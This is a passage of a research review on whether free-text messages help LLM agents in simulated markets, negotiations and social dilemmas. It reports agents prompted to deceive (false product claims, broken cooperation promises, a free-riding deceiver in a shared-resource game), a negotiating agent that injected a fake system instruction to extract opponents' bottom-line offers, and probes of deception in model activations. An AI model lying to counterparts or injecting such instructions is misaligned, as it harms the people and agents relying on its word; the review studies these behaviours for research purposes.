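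A lie can also cost the seller money directly. In the simulated markets of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o sellers chose both the true and the advertised quality of their products. A seller earned $4 on an honestly advertised high-quality product and $6 on a low-quality one advertised as high-quality. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and left a public rating. In one version of the market, sellers could also back a claim with a warrant, an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and the seller lost the deposit if the challenge succeeded.

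A seller who backs a false claim with a warrant loses $2 if a buyer successfully challenges it. Lying would earn less per item than honestly selling high quality once buyers challenged more than a quarter of these false claims. A seller can make a false claim without a warrant, but that gives buyers a reason to distrust it, much as a seller's silence does when claims must be true.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
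|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales of falsely advertised products | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Buyers learned the truth after every purchase in both versions, so the improvement came from the consequences for liars, not from revealing more facts. The claims were labels rather than free text, and each version was run only five times. But in a separate set of runs, where sellers could talk to each other and received messages about a price war, the number of false sales was about the same with warrants (8) as without (10).

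Yang and colleagues tested a penalty for platforms that never learn the truth and see only complaints. Some misled buyers don't complain, and some satisfied ones do so by mistake. The platform lowers a seller's rating r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the seller's complaint rate, τ is a level of complaints that the platform forgives, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The forgiven level protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. They kept all their sales under this rule and 91 percent under a flat penalty. The term λr makes the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers, because buyers scrutinise them less and so report fewer of their lies. With λ at about 3.6, the same excess of complaints costs a top-rated seller 4.6 times as much as one with a rating of zero.

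The penalty protected buyers by steering them away from dishonest sellers, but it hardly changed what sellers wrote. Sellers became more honest only when, after their rating fell, they were shown a request to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what they had been doing. The request didn't mention honesty. When it stayed in the prompt for the remaining rounds, the share of false features was 57 and 62 percentage points lower for the two models that lied most than for sellers who faced no penalty, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two. Explaining the link between lies, ratings and sales in every prompt worked much less well.

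### Claims that a buyer can check first

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) comes closest to changing whether claims can be checked while keeping the game the same. The sender might be selling a used car, applying for a job or making an insurance claim. The sender knows 12 or 24 attributes, and the receiver has tools that can check half of them. A car buyer can check the service records, for instance, but not the comfort of the ride. The sender makes claims about as many attributes as it likes and adds a short persuasive statement in free text. The receiver pays for a limited number of checks and then estimates every attribute. If a perfectly reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion.

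Senders mostly lied more about attributes the receiver couldn't check. In the games with 12 attributes, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.38 for misstating uncheckable attributes and 0.20 for misstating checkable ones, on a scale weighted by importance. GPT-5-mini scored 0.21 and 0.04. Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly lower for uncheckable attributes (0.17) than for checkable ones (0.21), and GPT-4.1-mini misstated nothing. Checkable and uncheckable attributes also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

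Mahmud and colleagues then replayed the games between a Grok 4.1 Fast sender and a GPT-5-mini receiver under two other rules. Without any checking, the sender invented and exaggerated much more, and the receiver's estimates were least accurate. When the receiver saw the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned, the sender almost stopped lying and left out unfavourable attributes instead, and the estimates were most accurate. Similarly, people in the experiment by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego passed on more information when the rules prevented false statements.

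This is good evidence that checking matters, but it comes from only one pair of models. The version without checking also removed the small cost of making each claim, which may explain some of the extra lying. Every version included free text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the statement helped or harmed the receiver.

The omissions matter because unravelling works only if receivers treat missing information as bad news. In the standard games with 24 attributes, senders left out attributes that made up at least half of the total importance. Receivers running on Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini assumed on average that the missing attributes were about as good as usual. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a sender may leave out a good attribute to save the cost of claiming it. But if receivers make the same assumption when proof is free, senders will benefit from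 hiding bad facts.

Some work on "verifiable" negotiation between agents checks whether messages follow the rules, not whether they are true. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) placed a program between two negotiating agents to block messages that were in the wrong format or broke the protocol's rules, such as an offer made after the deadline. The program could not detect whether an agent was lying about what it wanted. With two small Llama models and 30 negotiations per condition, it changed average efficiency by only +2.4 and −0.7 percentage points.

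### Which version of the hypothesis survives?

The existence of a fact behind a claim explains very little. In the worked game, the product's quality is a fact under every rule, yet the seller sells nothing under one rule and every good product under the others. The existence of a fact also doesn't distinguish GLEE's persuasion game from haggling, where valuations are facts too.

Revealing the truth after each round can help, but only if buyers punish lies and sellers respond to the punishment. GPT-5.1 customers often did not punish lies, and the sellers in Yang and colleagues' study largely ignored their falling ratings until a note pointed them out. Buyers in GLEE also learned each product's quality after the round, but free text still left them worse off.

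The surviving version of the hypothesis covers claims that a buyer can check before acting, and it reverses the original. When buyers can check claims in time, or can see that a lie would cost the seller money, they have good reason to believe what they hear. The theory and the replayed games of Mahmud and colleagues both support this. However, the benefit comes from the checking rather than the free text, since in the worked game a single checkable word, "good", is enough to sell every good product. No experiment has yet compared free text with such a word while varying whether the buyer can check it.

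## Does talk make bargains between AI agents better, and for whom?

AI agents that can write to each other while they bargain close slightly more deals than agents that exchange only numbers. In the best comparison so far, text didn't make the deals more valuable, and whether it favoured the buyer or the seller depended on the model.

Of the bargaining studies discussed here, only GLEE and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) have a version without text. In GLEE, text raised efficiency by up to 2 points when agents split a sum and made almost no difference when they haggled. The other studies compare models, instructions or styles among agents that all write, so they can show who bargains well in text but not how text affects the outcome.

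### What words can add to an offer

Even without text, an opening price of $60 sets an anchor, a number that pulls later offers towards it, and a refusal to go below $50 suggests a limit. Text can add a reason for the price, a threat to walk away, friendliness, or a statement of the agent's priorities. In theory, friendliness shouldn't matter much, and neither should a threat that would leave the agent worse off if it followed through. Stating priorities can matter a lot when the bargain covers more than one issue.

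Suppose a buyer and a supplier have to agree on a delivery date and a warranty length. Fast delivery is worth up to 80 points to the buyer, and a long warranty up to 20. The supplier gains up to 20 points from slow delivery and up to 80 from a short warranty. On each issue they can also settle anywhere in between, with each side's points changing in proportion.

| Agreement | Buyer | Supplier | Total |
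|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Fastest delivery, shortest warranty | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Delivery 60% of the way to the fastest, shortest warranty | 48 | 88 | 136 |

If neither side knows what the other wants most, meeting halfway on both issues looks fair. If both reveal their priorities, each can give way on the issue it cares less about, which negotiators call logrolling, and both get 80 points. But if only the buyer is open, the supplier can pretend to care just as much about delivery and offer a modest improvement on it in return for getting its way entirely on the warranty. The total still rises by 36 points, but the buyer gets 2 points less than if it had kept quiet. The buyer in Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's two-good example similarly lost out after the seller asked which good he valued more.

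When agents bargain only over price, they can't trade concessions across issues, so every dollar one side gains comes from the other. Messages can then increase their combined gains only by preventing delays and failed negotiations.

### The same negotiation without words

Liang and Xu ran 2,160 negotiations with text and another 2,160 in which agents could only send numbers and accept or reject offers. They used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and each model bargained against a copy of itself. The seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for 60. The two have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

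Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The total gain is largest if the order matches average demand, but to pay less, a buyer who expects to sell 80 units might pretend to expect only 40. If the buyer and seller then settled on 40 units, their combined gain would be 1,200 instead of roughly 2,160.

Efficiency here is the gain the two agents obtain as a share of the largest possible gain, ignoring losses from delay. A failed negotiation scores zero.

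| Models | With text | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Middle (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 96.4% | about 92.4% |
| Weakest (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 91.0% | 87.7% |
| All nine | 95.4% | 92.8% |

(The middle figure for numbers only follows from the other three in its column.)

Nearly all the benefit came from fewer failed negotiations. With text, 24 of the 2,160 negotiations ended without a deal, compared with about 78 when agents could send only numbers. When agents did reach a deal, they captured about 96 percent of the available gain with or without text.

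The strongest models captured 98 percent of the gain without text. These results are a better guide to newer models than GLEE's regression, which couldn't show whether the effect of text varied with a model's ability. They suggest that text will add very little to the efficiency of such a negotiation between newer models, if only because there is little left to gain. GPT-5.2 is already well behind OpenAI's current models.

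Text had much less effect on delay. With text, the agents took 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 3.15 without it and 1.25 in the equilibrium that Liang and Xu use as a benchmark. After losses from delay, agents with text kept only 66 percent of the largest possible gain, compared with 96 percent in the equilibrium.

A high rate of agreement can also include bad deals. In the negotiations with text, the weakest models signed contracts that lost money for one side 19.2 percent of the time, despite instructions to refuse them. The middle models did so 0.6 percent of the time, and the strongest never did. Some of the extra deals that text produced among the weakest models may therefore have been ones that one side should have refused.

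Text did not consistently favour buyers or sellers. When GPT-5-mini bargained with itself, the buyer got 41.9 percent of the gain with text and 51.3 percent without it, so text helped the seller. Text also helped the seller with GPT-4o-mini, but it helped the buyer with Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. The other five models, including GPT-5.2, showed no detectable change, and the buyer's average share across all nine hardly changed. A firm would have to test its agents' model to learn whether switching off text would favour buyers, sellers or neither.

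### Warm agents and failed negotiations

Another way to study the effect of talk is to compare agents that talk differently. In a competition run from MIT in February 2025, people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then bargained with one another. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) analysed 180,098 of these negotiations in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, since published in the journal PNAS. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 and the least efficient of the nine in Liang and Xu's experiment.

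In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final round, each of 197 agents met every other agent in both roles, in three scenarios: a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a used chair. The furniture negotiations concerned price alone. The contracts covered several issues that mattered differently to the two sides, so they could increase their combined points by each conceding on issues they cared less about (logrolling). An agent that made no deal got nothing extra in the furniture negotiations and 500 points in the contract negotiations, where the maximum was 3,500.

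Vaccaro and colleagues measured each agent's style from its instructions rather than its messages. GPT-4.5 scored every set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy with the other side's needs, and separately for dominance, meaning firmness in pressing one's own interests. An agent could therefore be high on both. One of the researchers scored a fifth of the instructions by hand, and those scores closely matched GPT-4.5's. Agents with warmer instructions did express more thanks and ask more questions in their messages.

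The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts each result from the agent's warmth and dominance. The table gives the estimated effect of 50 more points of warmth, first across all negotiations and then only among those that ended in a deal.

| Scenario | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Own result, all | Own result, deals only | Joint result, all | Joint result, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
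| Table | 75% | +$6 | −$6 | – | – |
| Chair | 68% | +$3 | −$1 | – | – |
| Employment contract | 69% | +112 points | −33 points | +338 points | +3 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | +226 points | −90 points | +522 points | −7 points |

Warmer agents did better overall because they made more deals, but they earned less from each deal. The $1 loss on the chair and both joint results for completed deals could be due to chance. By contrast, an agent called "The Art of the Deal" was told that only winning mattered. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to earn much for itself, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

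Whether a pair made a deal accounts for almost all the variation in total value. A completed employment contract created about 4,300 points between the two sides, typically give or take about 87, while a failed negotiation left them with 1,000. The completed deals show no sign that warmth helped agents discover each other's priorities and make better trades, even though warm agents asked more questions.

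An agent's warmth seems to have benefited its counterpart more than the agent itself. By rough estimates, when an agent scored 50 points higher on warmth in the rental negotiations, the two sides together earned 522 more points, of which the warmer agent got 226. In the employment negotiations, they earned 338 more, of which the warmer agent got 112.

Dominance had less effect. Among completed deals, a dominance score 50 points higher was associated with about $4 more on the chair and 28 more points in the employment contract, but no detectable gain on the table or in the rental contract. An agent can also combine the two traits. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, and then to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. MIT Sloan reports that it did well at both making deals and earning value for itself.

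These results don't show that a friendly tone causes agreement. The researchers didn't assign warmth at random, and an instruction to care about the other side's needs may lead an agent to accept worse offers as well as write kinder messages. Warm agents' lower earnings per deal fit that explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, in which warm agents close additional deals with the hardest bargainers and so lower their average. An experiment could separate tone from concessions by fixing the offers and randomly varying the words around them. Style also explains little about any one negotiation, since warmth and dominance together account for at most 1 percent of the variation in what agents earned.

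The advantage of warmth may be smaller with better models. GPT-4o-mini agents failed to agree in a quarter to over a third of their negotiations, partly because entrants had told some of them to be ruthless. The strongest models in Liang and Xu's experiment always reached agreement when they could write. If warmth helps by preventing breakdowns, it would help little among agents that rarely break off, and warm agents might still earn less per deal. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, describes another limit in Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*: a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side treats it coldly.

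Free text also gave the agents a way to attack each other. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, and promised that the agent wouldn't see the answers. When an opponent later made a worse offer than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" The trick made it one of the best agents at claiming value, though it ranked in the bottom 12 percent for the impression it left on opponents. An agent that could send only a price could not have used this trick, which deliberately exploited the danger shown in the delivery and warranty example.

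By contrast, the agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations relied on analysis that it kept out of its messages. Before making offers, it worked through its own priorities and limits and the other side's likely priorities. It also ranked in the 99th percentile for total value created.

### Nearly every deal closes, but on different terms

More recent models rarely fail to agree, so in benchmarks they now differ mainly in the terms they get. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each run a simulated business for a year and buy stock from suppliers. Every model reached a deal in at least 96 percent of the negotiations it concluded with honest suppliers, a figure that excludes the 10.9 percent of sessions that models opened and never returned to. But the share of the bargaining range they kept ran from 60 percent for Kimi K2.6 to 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The choice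 of model affected this share four times as much as the supplier's type of behaviour did.

Models also bargain differently, even when they reach deals about equally often. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports deal rates of about 92 to 98 percent among leading models of 2025. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made larger concessions than any other seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash closed deals quickly as a buyer but captured less of the gain. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro earned the most across the two roles.

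*The Language of Bargaining* (2026) changed the language agents bargained in while keeping the game the same. Agents agreed 97 percent of the time in English and always in Hindi, and the seller's gain averaged 7.12 out of 20 in English and 8.22 in Hindi. Individual results within each language varied far more than these averages differed, so the language had at most a small effect on how the gains were divided.

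The newest and possibly most relevant comparison is still hard to use. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that Yale researchers ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models and found which one prevails and why. The announcement does not identify the models, the winner or the underlying paper. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), by a mainly Yale team, had introduced a negotiation benchmark in February, but nothing in the announcement links the two.

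### Stronger agents against weaker ones

If the terms of a deal depend on which model negotiates it, a person with a weaker agent may lose money to a person with a stronger one. The best test of this with real people and goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised items, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without checking with anyone.

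Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, but employees exchanged actual goods for the deals in only one. In that market, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. A second market also used only Opus. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

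Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These estimates imply that an item would sell for $5.13 more when Opus sold to Haiku than when Haiku sold to Opus, about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The estimates cover only completed sales, so they may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

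The price gap reflects only how buyers and sellers split the gains from a deal. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. This doesn't necessarily mean that better agents created more value overall, because some of those deals may have replaced ones that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

The participants didn't seem to notice who had the weaker agent. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. These averages are weak evidence of fairness, because ratings on opposite sides of 4 can cancel out. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, this could happen when a Haiku user overpaid as a buyer and undersold as a seller.

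Rankings of whole markets give a slightly different result. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This split could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real preference for the stronger agent.

Agents wrote freely in all four of Project Deal's markets, so the experiment can show the effect of unequal skill but not of talk. Opus may have argued better, or it may only have named better prices. It sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and attracting several bidders, while Haiku asked for $40 and got $35. The opening prices alone could explain much of that gap. To find out, Anthropic would need to run more markets with the same random assignment of models, but let agents only post items and exchange bids.

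Liang and Xu's negotiations without text suggest that much of the gap would remain. When the agents could write text, the buyer's average share in self-play was 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's. Similar differences persisted when the agents could send only numbers, so they must come at least partly from how the models choose and judge offers.

In their experiments, the stronger model bargained better within OpenAI's family, but general ability was a poor guide across companies. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with GPT-5-mini, against the same GPT-5.2 seller, lowered the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. Qwen3-Max created nearly as much total value as the other two leading models when it played itself, yet as a seller against them it kept only 27 percent of the gain, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining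 in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining performance.

The structure of the negotiation can matter more than the choice of model. In the MERIT benchmark, buyers of every model did worse against a monopolist. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, both agents knew how much each side would lose from delay. These losses explained 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's design produced in the split.

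Instructions had mixed effects. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference to the prices it got, once Anthropic adjusted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers asked for in their interviews. *Agentic Interactions*, an experiment in which people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, found that results depended systematically on who had written the instructions, and that outcomes were at least as spread out as when people negotiated for themselves. In the MIT competition, all the agents used the same model, so they differed mainly in their instructions. The difference between Opus and Haiku is larger, and may outweigh the effect of an instruction about tactics.

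A weak agent can also fail the person it represents without meeting a stronger one. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900, which would be a success if measured only by completed deals. The same research found that weaker selling agents earned up to 14 percent less profit than in negotiations between equals.

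Even capable agents can create only limited value if they don't know what their users want. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, employees in six offices brought books to give away, and each sent a Claude agent to trade for one they would enjoy. After a five-minute chat with its user, an agent correctly predicted which of two books the user would prefer 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their users' tastes, not because they traded badly. In such a market, a longer conversation between each user and their agent might create more value than a longer one between the agents.

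## Does talk help AI agents cooperate in social dilemmas?

Like people, AI agents usually cooperate more in social dilemmas when they can talk, and the measured effects are much larger than in bargaining. In one experiment with four small models, messages raised the share of rounds in which both players of a prisoner's dilemma cooperated from 42 to 72 percent, but much of that increase came from two models that played very strangely without messages. When four agents shared a common resource, messages helped a liar far more than anyone else.

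### Recovering from a defection

In November 2026, Tirapongprasert and colleagues reported an experiment in which agents running on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from 2025, played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each pairing of agents played 15 games, with and without messages. A program flipped a tenth of all moves at random, so a defection could be deliberate or accidental.

There were three types of agents, whose prompts differed by a line or two. Benevolent agents were told that they cared about the opponent's payoff as much as their own and did not wish to deceive, but would defend their score against exploitation. Deceptive agents were told that they cared more about their own payoff and might consider misleading the opponent. Neutral agents pursued their own long-run interest.

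After a round in which both players defected, neutral agents went back to cooperating 9 percent of the time without messages and 22 percent of the time with them. At those rates, an agent would take about 11 rounds on average to try cooperating again without messages, and four or five with them.

Two of the games show what went wrong without messages. In the silent game, two neutral agents cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other. Each then reacted to the other's last move, and one went back to cooperating just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had given up on the other, and both defected until the end. In the game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward", and both cooperated in round 18 and in most rounds after that.

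Tirapongprasert and colleagues argue that messages help agents tell an accident from an attack. An agent can safely forgive a partner whose messages reliably predict its moves. The neutral agents' messages did predict their moves. Each message removed 0.49 bits of uncertainty about the sender's next move, compared with 0.50 bits for benevolent agents and 0.02 for deceptive ones. One bit would fully settle a choice between two equally likely moves.

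The prompts suggest a slightly different mechanism, because they list the moves that took effect rather than the ones the agents intended. If the program flips an agent's move to defection, the agent reads in the next round that it "chose" to defect, and it has no record of the accident. It can't reliably explain the defection, but it can still announce what it will do next, as the agent in the example did. That may be all the partner needs, since both players do better if they return to cooperation together.

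### Liars in the prisoner's dilemma

Lying didn't pay in these two-player games. The deceptive agents broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, compared with about 1 percent for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. But their partners could respond by defecting, and did. These are the average points per round for the agent named in each row, apparently from the games with messages:

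| Agent | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Because of the random flips, two agents that always meant to cooperate would average 2.89 points, and two that always meant to defect would average 1.29. A deceptive agent earned slightly more than the neutral agent it lied to, but much less than a neutral agent would have earned in its place.

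Tirapongprasert and colleagues used such payoffs to simulate which types would spread through a population. They repeated the simulation with 2,000 resampled versions of the data to allow for chance. Without messages, a population of neutral agents was stable in 86 percent of the versions and one of deceptive agents in 26 percent. With messages, deceptive agents died out, and a population of benevolent agents was stable in 70 percent of the versions.

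Benevolent agents can take over from neutral ones because they earn slightly more, 2.34 points to the neutral agents' 2.33. Once they have taken over, they earn only 1.90 points from each other, less than the neutral population they replaced. They intended to cooperate in only 33 percent of rounds with messages and 28 percent without, possibly because the instruction to defend their score made them quick to retaliate.

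The researchers also looked for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, which they measured at the point where a deceptive agent stated its move. They considered rounds in which the agent promised to cooperate but the recorded move was a defection, either because the agent had meant to defect or because the program had flipped its move. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity told the two cases apart perfectly, scoring 1 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A classifier given the facts in the prompt scored 0.76, and one given the message scored 0.65. The agent's written reasoning didn't reveal an intention to lie.

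This is weak evidence that the model represents deception itself. The recording captures the model's internal activity just before it writes "Cooperate" or "Defect", when that activity must already determine the next word. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting the chosen move, whether or not the model planned to mislead. The agent wrote its promise afterwards, and activity recorded during that writing would make a better test. Only 25 of the 1,261 rounds in the comparison involved a flipped move.

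### Why a shared good protects the cheat

Four agents played the game of apples and pollution. Pollution rises by 8 units each round, and every agent that cleans removes 4, so two cleaners keep it steady. Once pollution passes 15 units, the crop starts to shrink, and at 100 units nothing grows. The agents that harvest split the whole crop equally, and those that clean get nothing that round.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues placed one agent of a different type in a group of three. The table gives average apples per round, first in silence and then with messages:

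| Group | The lone agent | Each of the other three | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive among benevolent | 3.76 → 7.13 | 2.14 → 1.38 | 10.18 → 11.27 |
| Deceptive among neutral | 3.92 → 7.87 | 2.03 → 1.21 | 10.01 → 11.50 |
| Neutral among benevolent | 4.03 → 1.50 | 1.72 → 2.39 | 9.19 → 8.67 |
| Benevolent among neutral | 2.03 → 2.17 | 2.45 → 2.07 | 9.38 → 8.38 |

When everyone could talk, a lone deceiver grouped with three benevolent agents nearly doubled its harvest, and the others each lost about a third of theirs. The deceiver had promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which it harvested. Unlike a victim in the prisoner's dilemma, who can stop cooperating with one particular cheat, the honest agents can punish the deceiver only by not cleaning, which ruins the crop for everyone. They also cannot keep it out of the orchard.

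The prompts name the agents that harvested and cleaned in recent rounds, so the others could identify the cheat. This conflicts with Tirapongprasert and colleagues' further suggestion that blame is anonymous when messages go to the whole group. However, the other agents had no way to punish only the cheat.

The group's total rose because the honest agents cleaned more. In silence, the three of them cleaned about 62 percent of the time, an average of 1.9 cleaners per round, just short of the two needed. With messages, they cleaned 71 to 78 percent of the time, or 2.1 to 2.3 cleaners, which was enough to keep the crop healthy without the deceiver's help. A deceiver that keeps harvesting also prevents waste, because one harvester can collect the whole crop. In groups without a deceiver, talk sometimes led too many agents to clean at once, leaving apples unpicked. Talk therefore improved efficiency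 in groups with a deceiver, while the deceiver's share of the total rose from 37 to 63 percent.

Talk had the opposite effect on a neutral newcomer. Without messages, a neutral agent took even more from three benevolent agents than a deceptive one did, but with messages it ended up with less than the benevolent agents. So talk can turn an honest free rider into a contributor, though here it slightly lowered the group's total.

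### Steadier play among small models

Lorè and colleagues ran 19,200 ten-round games in September 2026. They used four small models (Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5), four types of game, and six framings for each, such as a business deal or a matter between teammates. Their main measure was how often an agent changed its move from one round to the next. Messages lowered this rate from 63.8 to 18.9 percent.

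Steadier play could have meant steady defection, but cooperation and payoffs rose as well:

| Game | Both cooperate, silent | Both cooperate, messages | Points per round, silent | Points per round, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 72% | 2.34 | 2.74 |
| Stag hunt | 56% | 83% | 3.38 | 4.37 |
| Snowdrift | 48% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.81 |
| Harmony | 58% | 83% | 3.40 | 4.43 |

(In snowdrift, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In harmony, cooperating is best whatever the other player does.)

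The results for harmony show that mistrust was not the only obstacle to cooperation. Agents in that game need no reassurance, yet in silence both cooperated in only 58 percent of rounds, because two of the models alternated mechanically. Across the four games, 92 percent of silent Qwen agents and 83 percent of silent Granite agents changed their move after every round. An agent choosing at random between the two moves would change its move only half the time.

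Messages broke this habit, which explains much of the average gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, they raised Qwen's cooperation rate from 44 to 91 percent and Granite's from 48 to 76 percent. The rate rose by only about 10 points for Gemma and Falcon, which started at 72 and 70 percent. In the stag hunt, those two models already cooperated around 90 percent of the time, and messages made almost no difference. Other models probably respond more like Gemma and Falcon, unless they also alternate when they can't send messages.

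Talk made models reliably steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and less steady in five. In all five, Lorè and colleagues had framed the game as a social or team interaction.

### Would any extra text do?

An agent that receives a message also has more text in its prompt, and more text can change a model's output whatever it says. Lorè and colleagues tested this by replaying decisions with irrelevant sentences in place of the partner's message. The table gives the estimated reduction in switching, in percentage points, compared with deleting the message:

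| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Irrelevant text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant text labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

The real message worked clearly better than plain irrelevant text only for Qwen. The two worked about equally well for Falcon and Gemma, and the irrelevant text worked better for Granite. When both texts carried the partner's label, the real message did better in all four models, by 5 to 21 points. But part of this advantage comes from the harm done by irrelevant text under the partner's label, because a partner that responds to a strategic choice with a remark about the colour of the sky is unpredictable.

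The latest message accounts for only a small part of the effect. Messages cut Granite's switching by 73.5 points over complete games, but deleting just the latest message in the replays made almost no difference. The rest of the effect must come from earlier messages, from the agent's own writing, or from a game history that had already become steadier. The replays measured switching rather than cooperation, so they can't show whether irrelevant text would have made the agents more cooperative.

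The effect of a message's content depended on what the partner had just done. If the partner had just cooperated, a message announcing selfish aims made Gemma 12 percentage points more likely to switch than a message about mutual benefit did. If the partner had just defected, the selfish message made Gemma 24 points less likely to switch. Lorè and colleagues also found a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguishes the two kinds of message. Removing the pattern from Qwen during prisoner's dilemmas raised switching from 6 to 70 percent, but they didn't check whether removing a random pattern would have done the same.

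In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) directly tested how extra text affects cooperation. They ran 26,880 games with GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish. Some pairs played without messages, some wrote to each other in English, and some exchanged lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. In another condition, a program inserted random numbers where the messages would have been. Random numbers can't communicate anything, so any effect they have comes from the extra text.

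Random numbers sometimes raised cooperation and sometimes lowered it. In a single prisoner's dilemma, two cooperative Mistral agents cooperated about 60 percent of the time when they saw random numbers and at least 85 percent of the time in the other conditions. In games of ten rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more in the last round with any kind of message than in silence, and random numbers tended to raise cooperation more than English did. If talk had been compared only with silence, the increase would have been attributed to communication, even though meaningless text can also produce it.

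### Stag hunts

Talk had its largest effect in the stag hunt of Madmoun and Lahlou. Four agents, each running on a different model from 2024, got 10 points each if all of them hunted the stag. If anyone hunted a hare, the hare hunters got 3 points and the stag hunters got nothing. An agent expects more points from hunting the stag if it thinks the chance that all three others will join is above 30 percent, which means about 67 percent for each if they decide independently. The cooperation rate was zero without communication and 96.7 percent when each agent could first broadcast one word, usually "stag".

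This supports Farrell and Rabin's view that talk helps players in a stag hunt, but the prompts also encouraged the talking agents to coordinate. Each was asked for a message that would "help you coordinate with others", and later to consider whether the others' words signalled an intention to cooperate. The silent agents received no similar prompts. Comparing the talking agents with a silent group given the same encouragement would show how much the message itself added.

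In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) found that small changes in the instructions can greatly affect cooperation in this game. They let each agent read the messages of only two of the other three players. When the prompt explained this restriction, all four agents hunted the stag in 5 percent of rounds. When the prompt mentioned neither the restriction nor the number of players, they did so in every round. Agents could read the same number of messages in both versions, so the difference came from what they knew about the messages they couldn't see.

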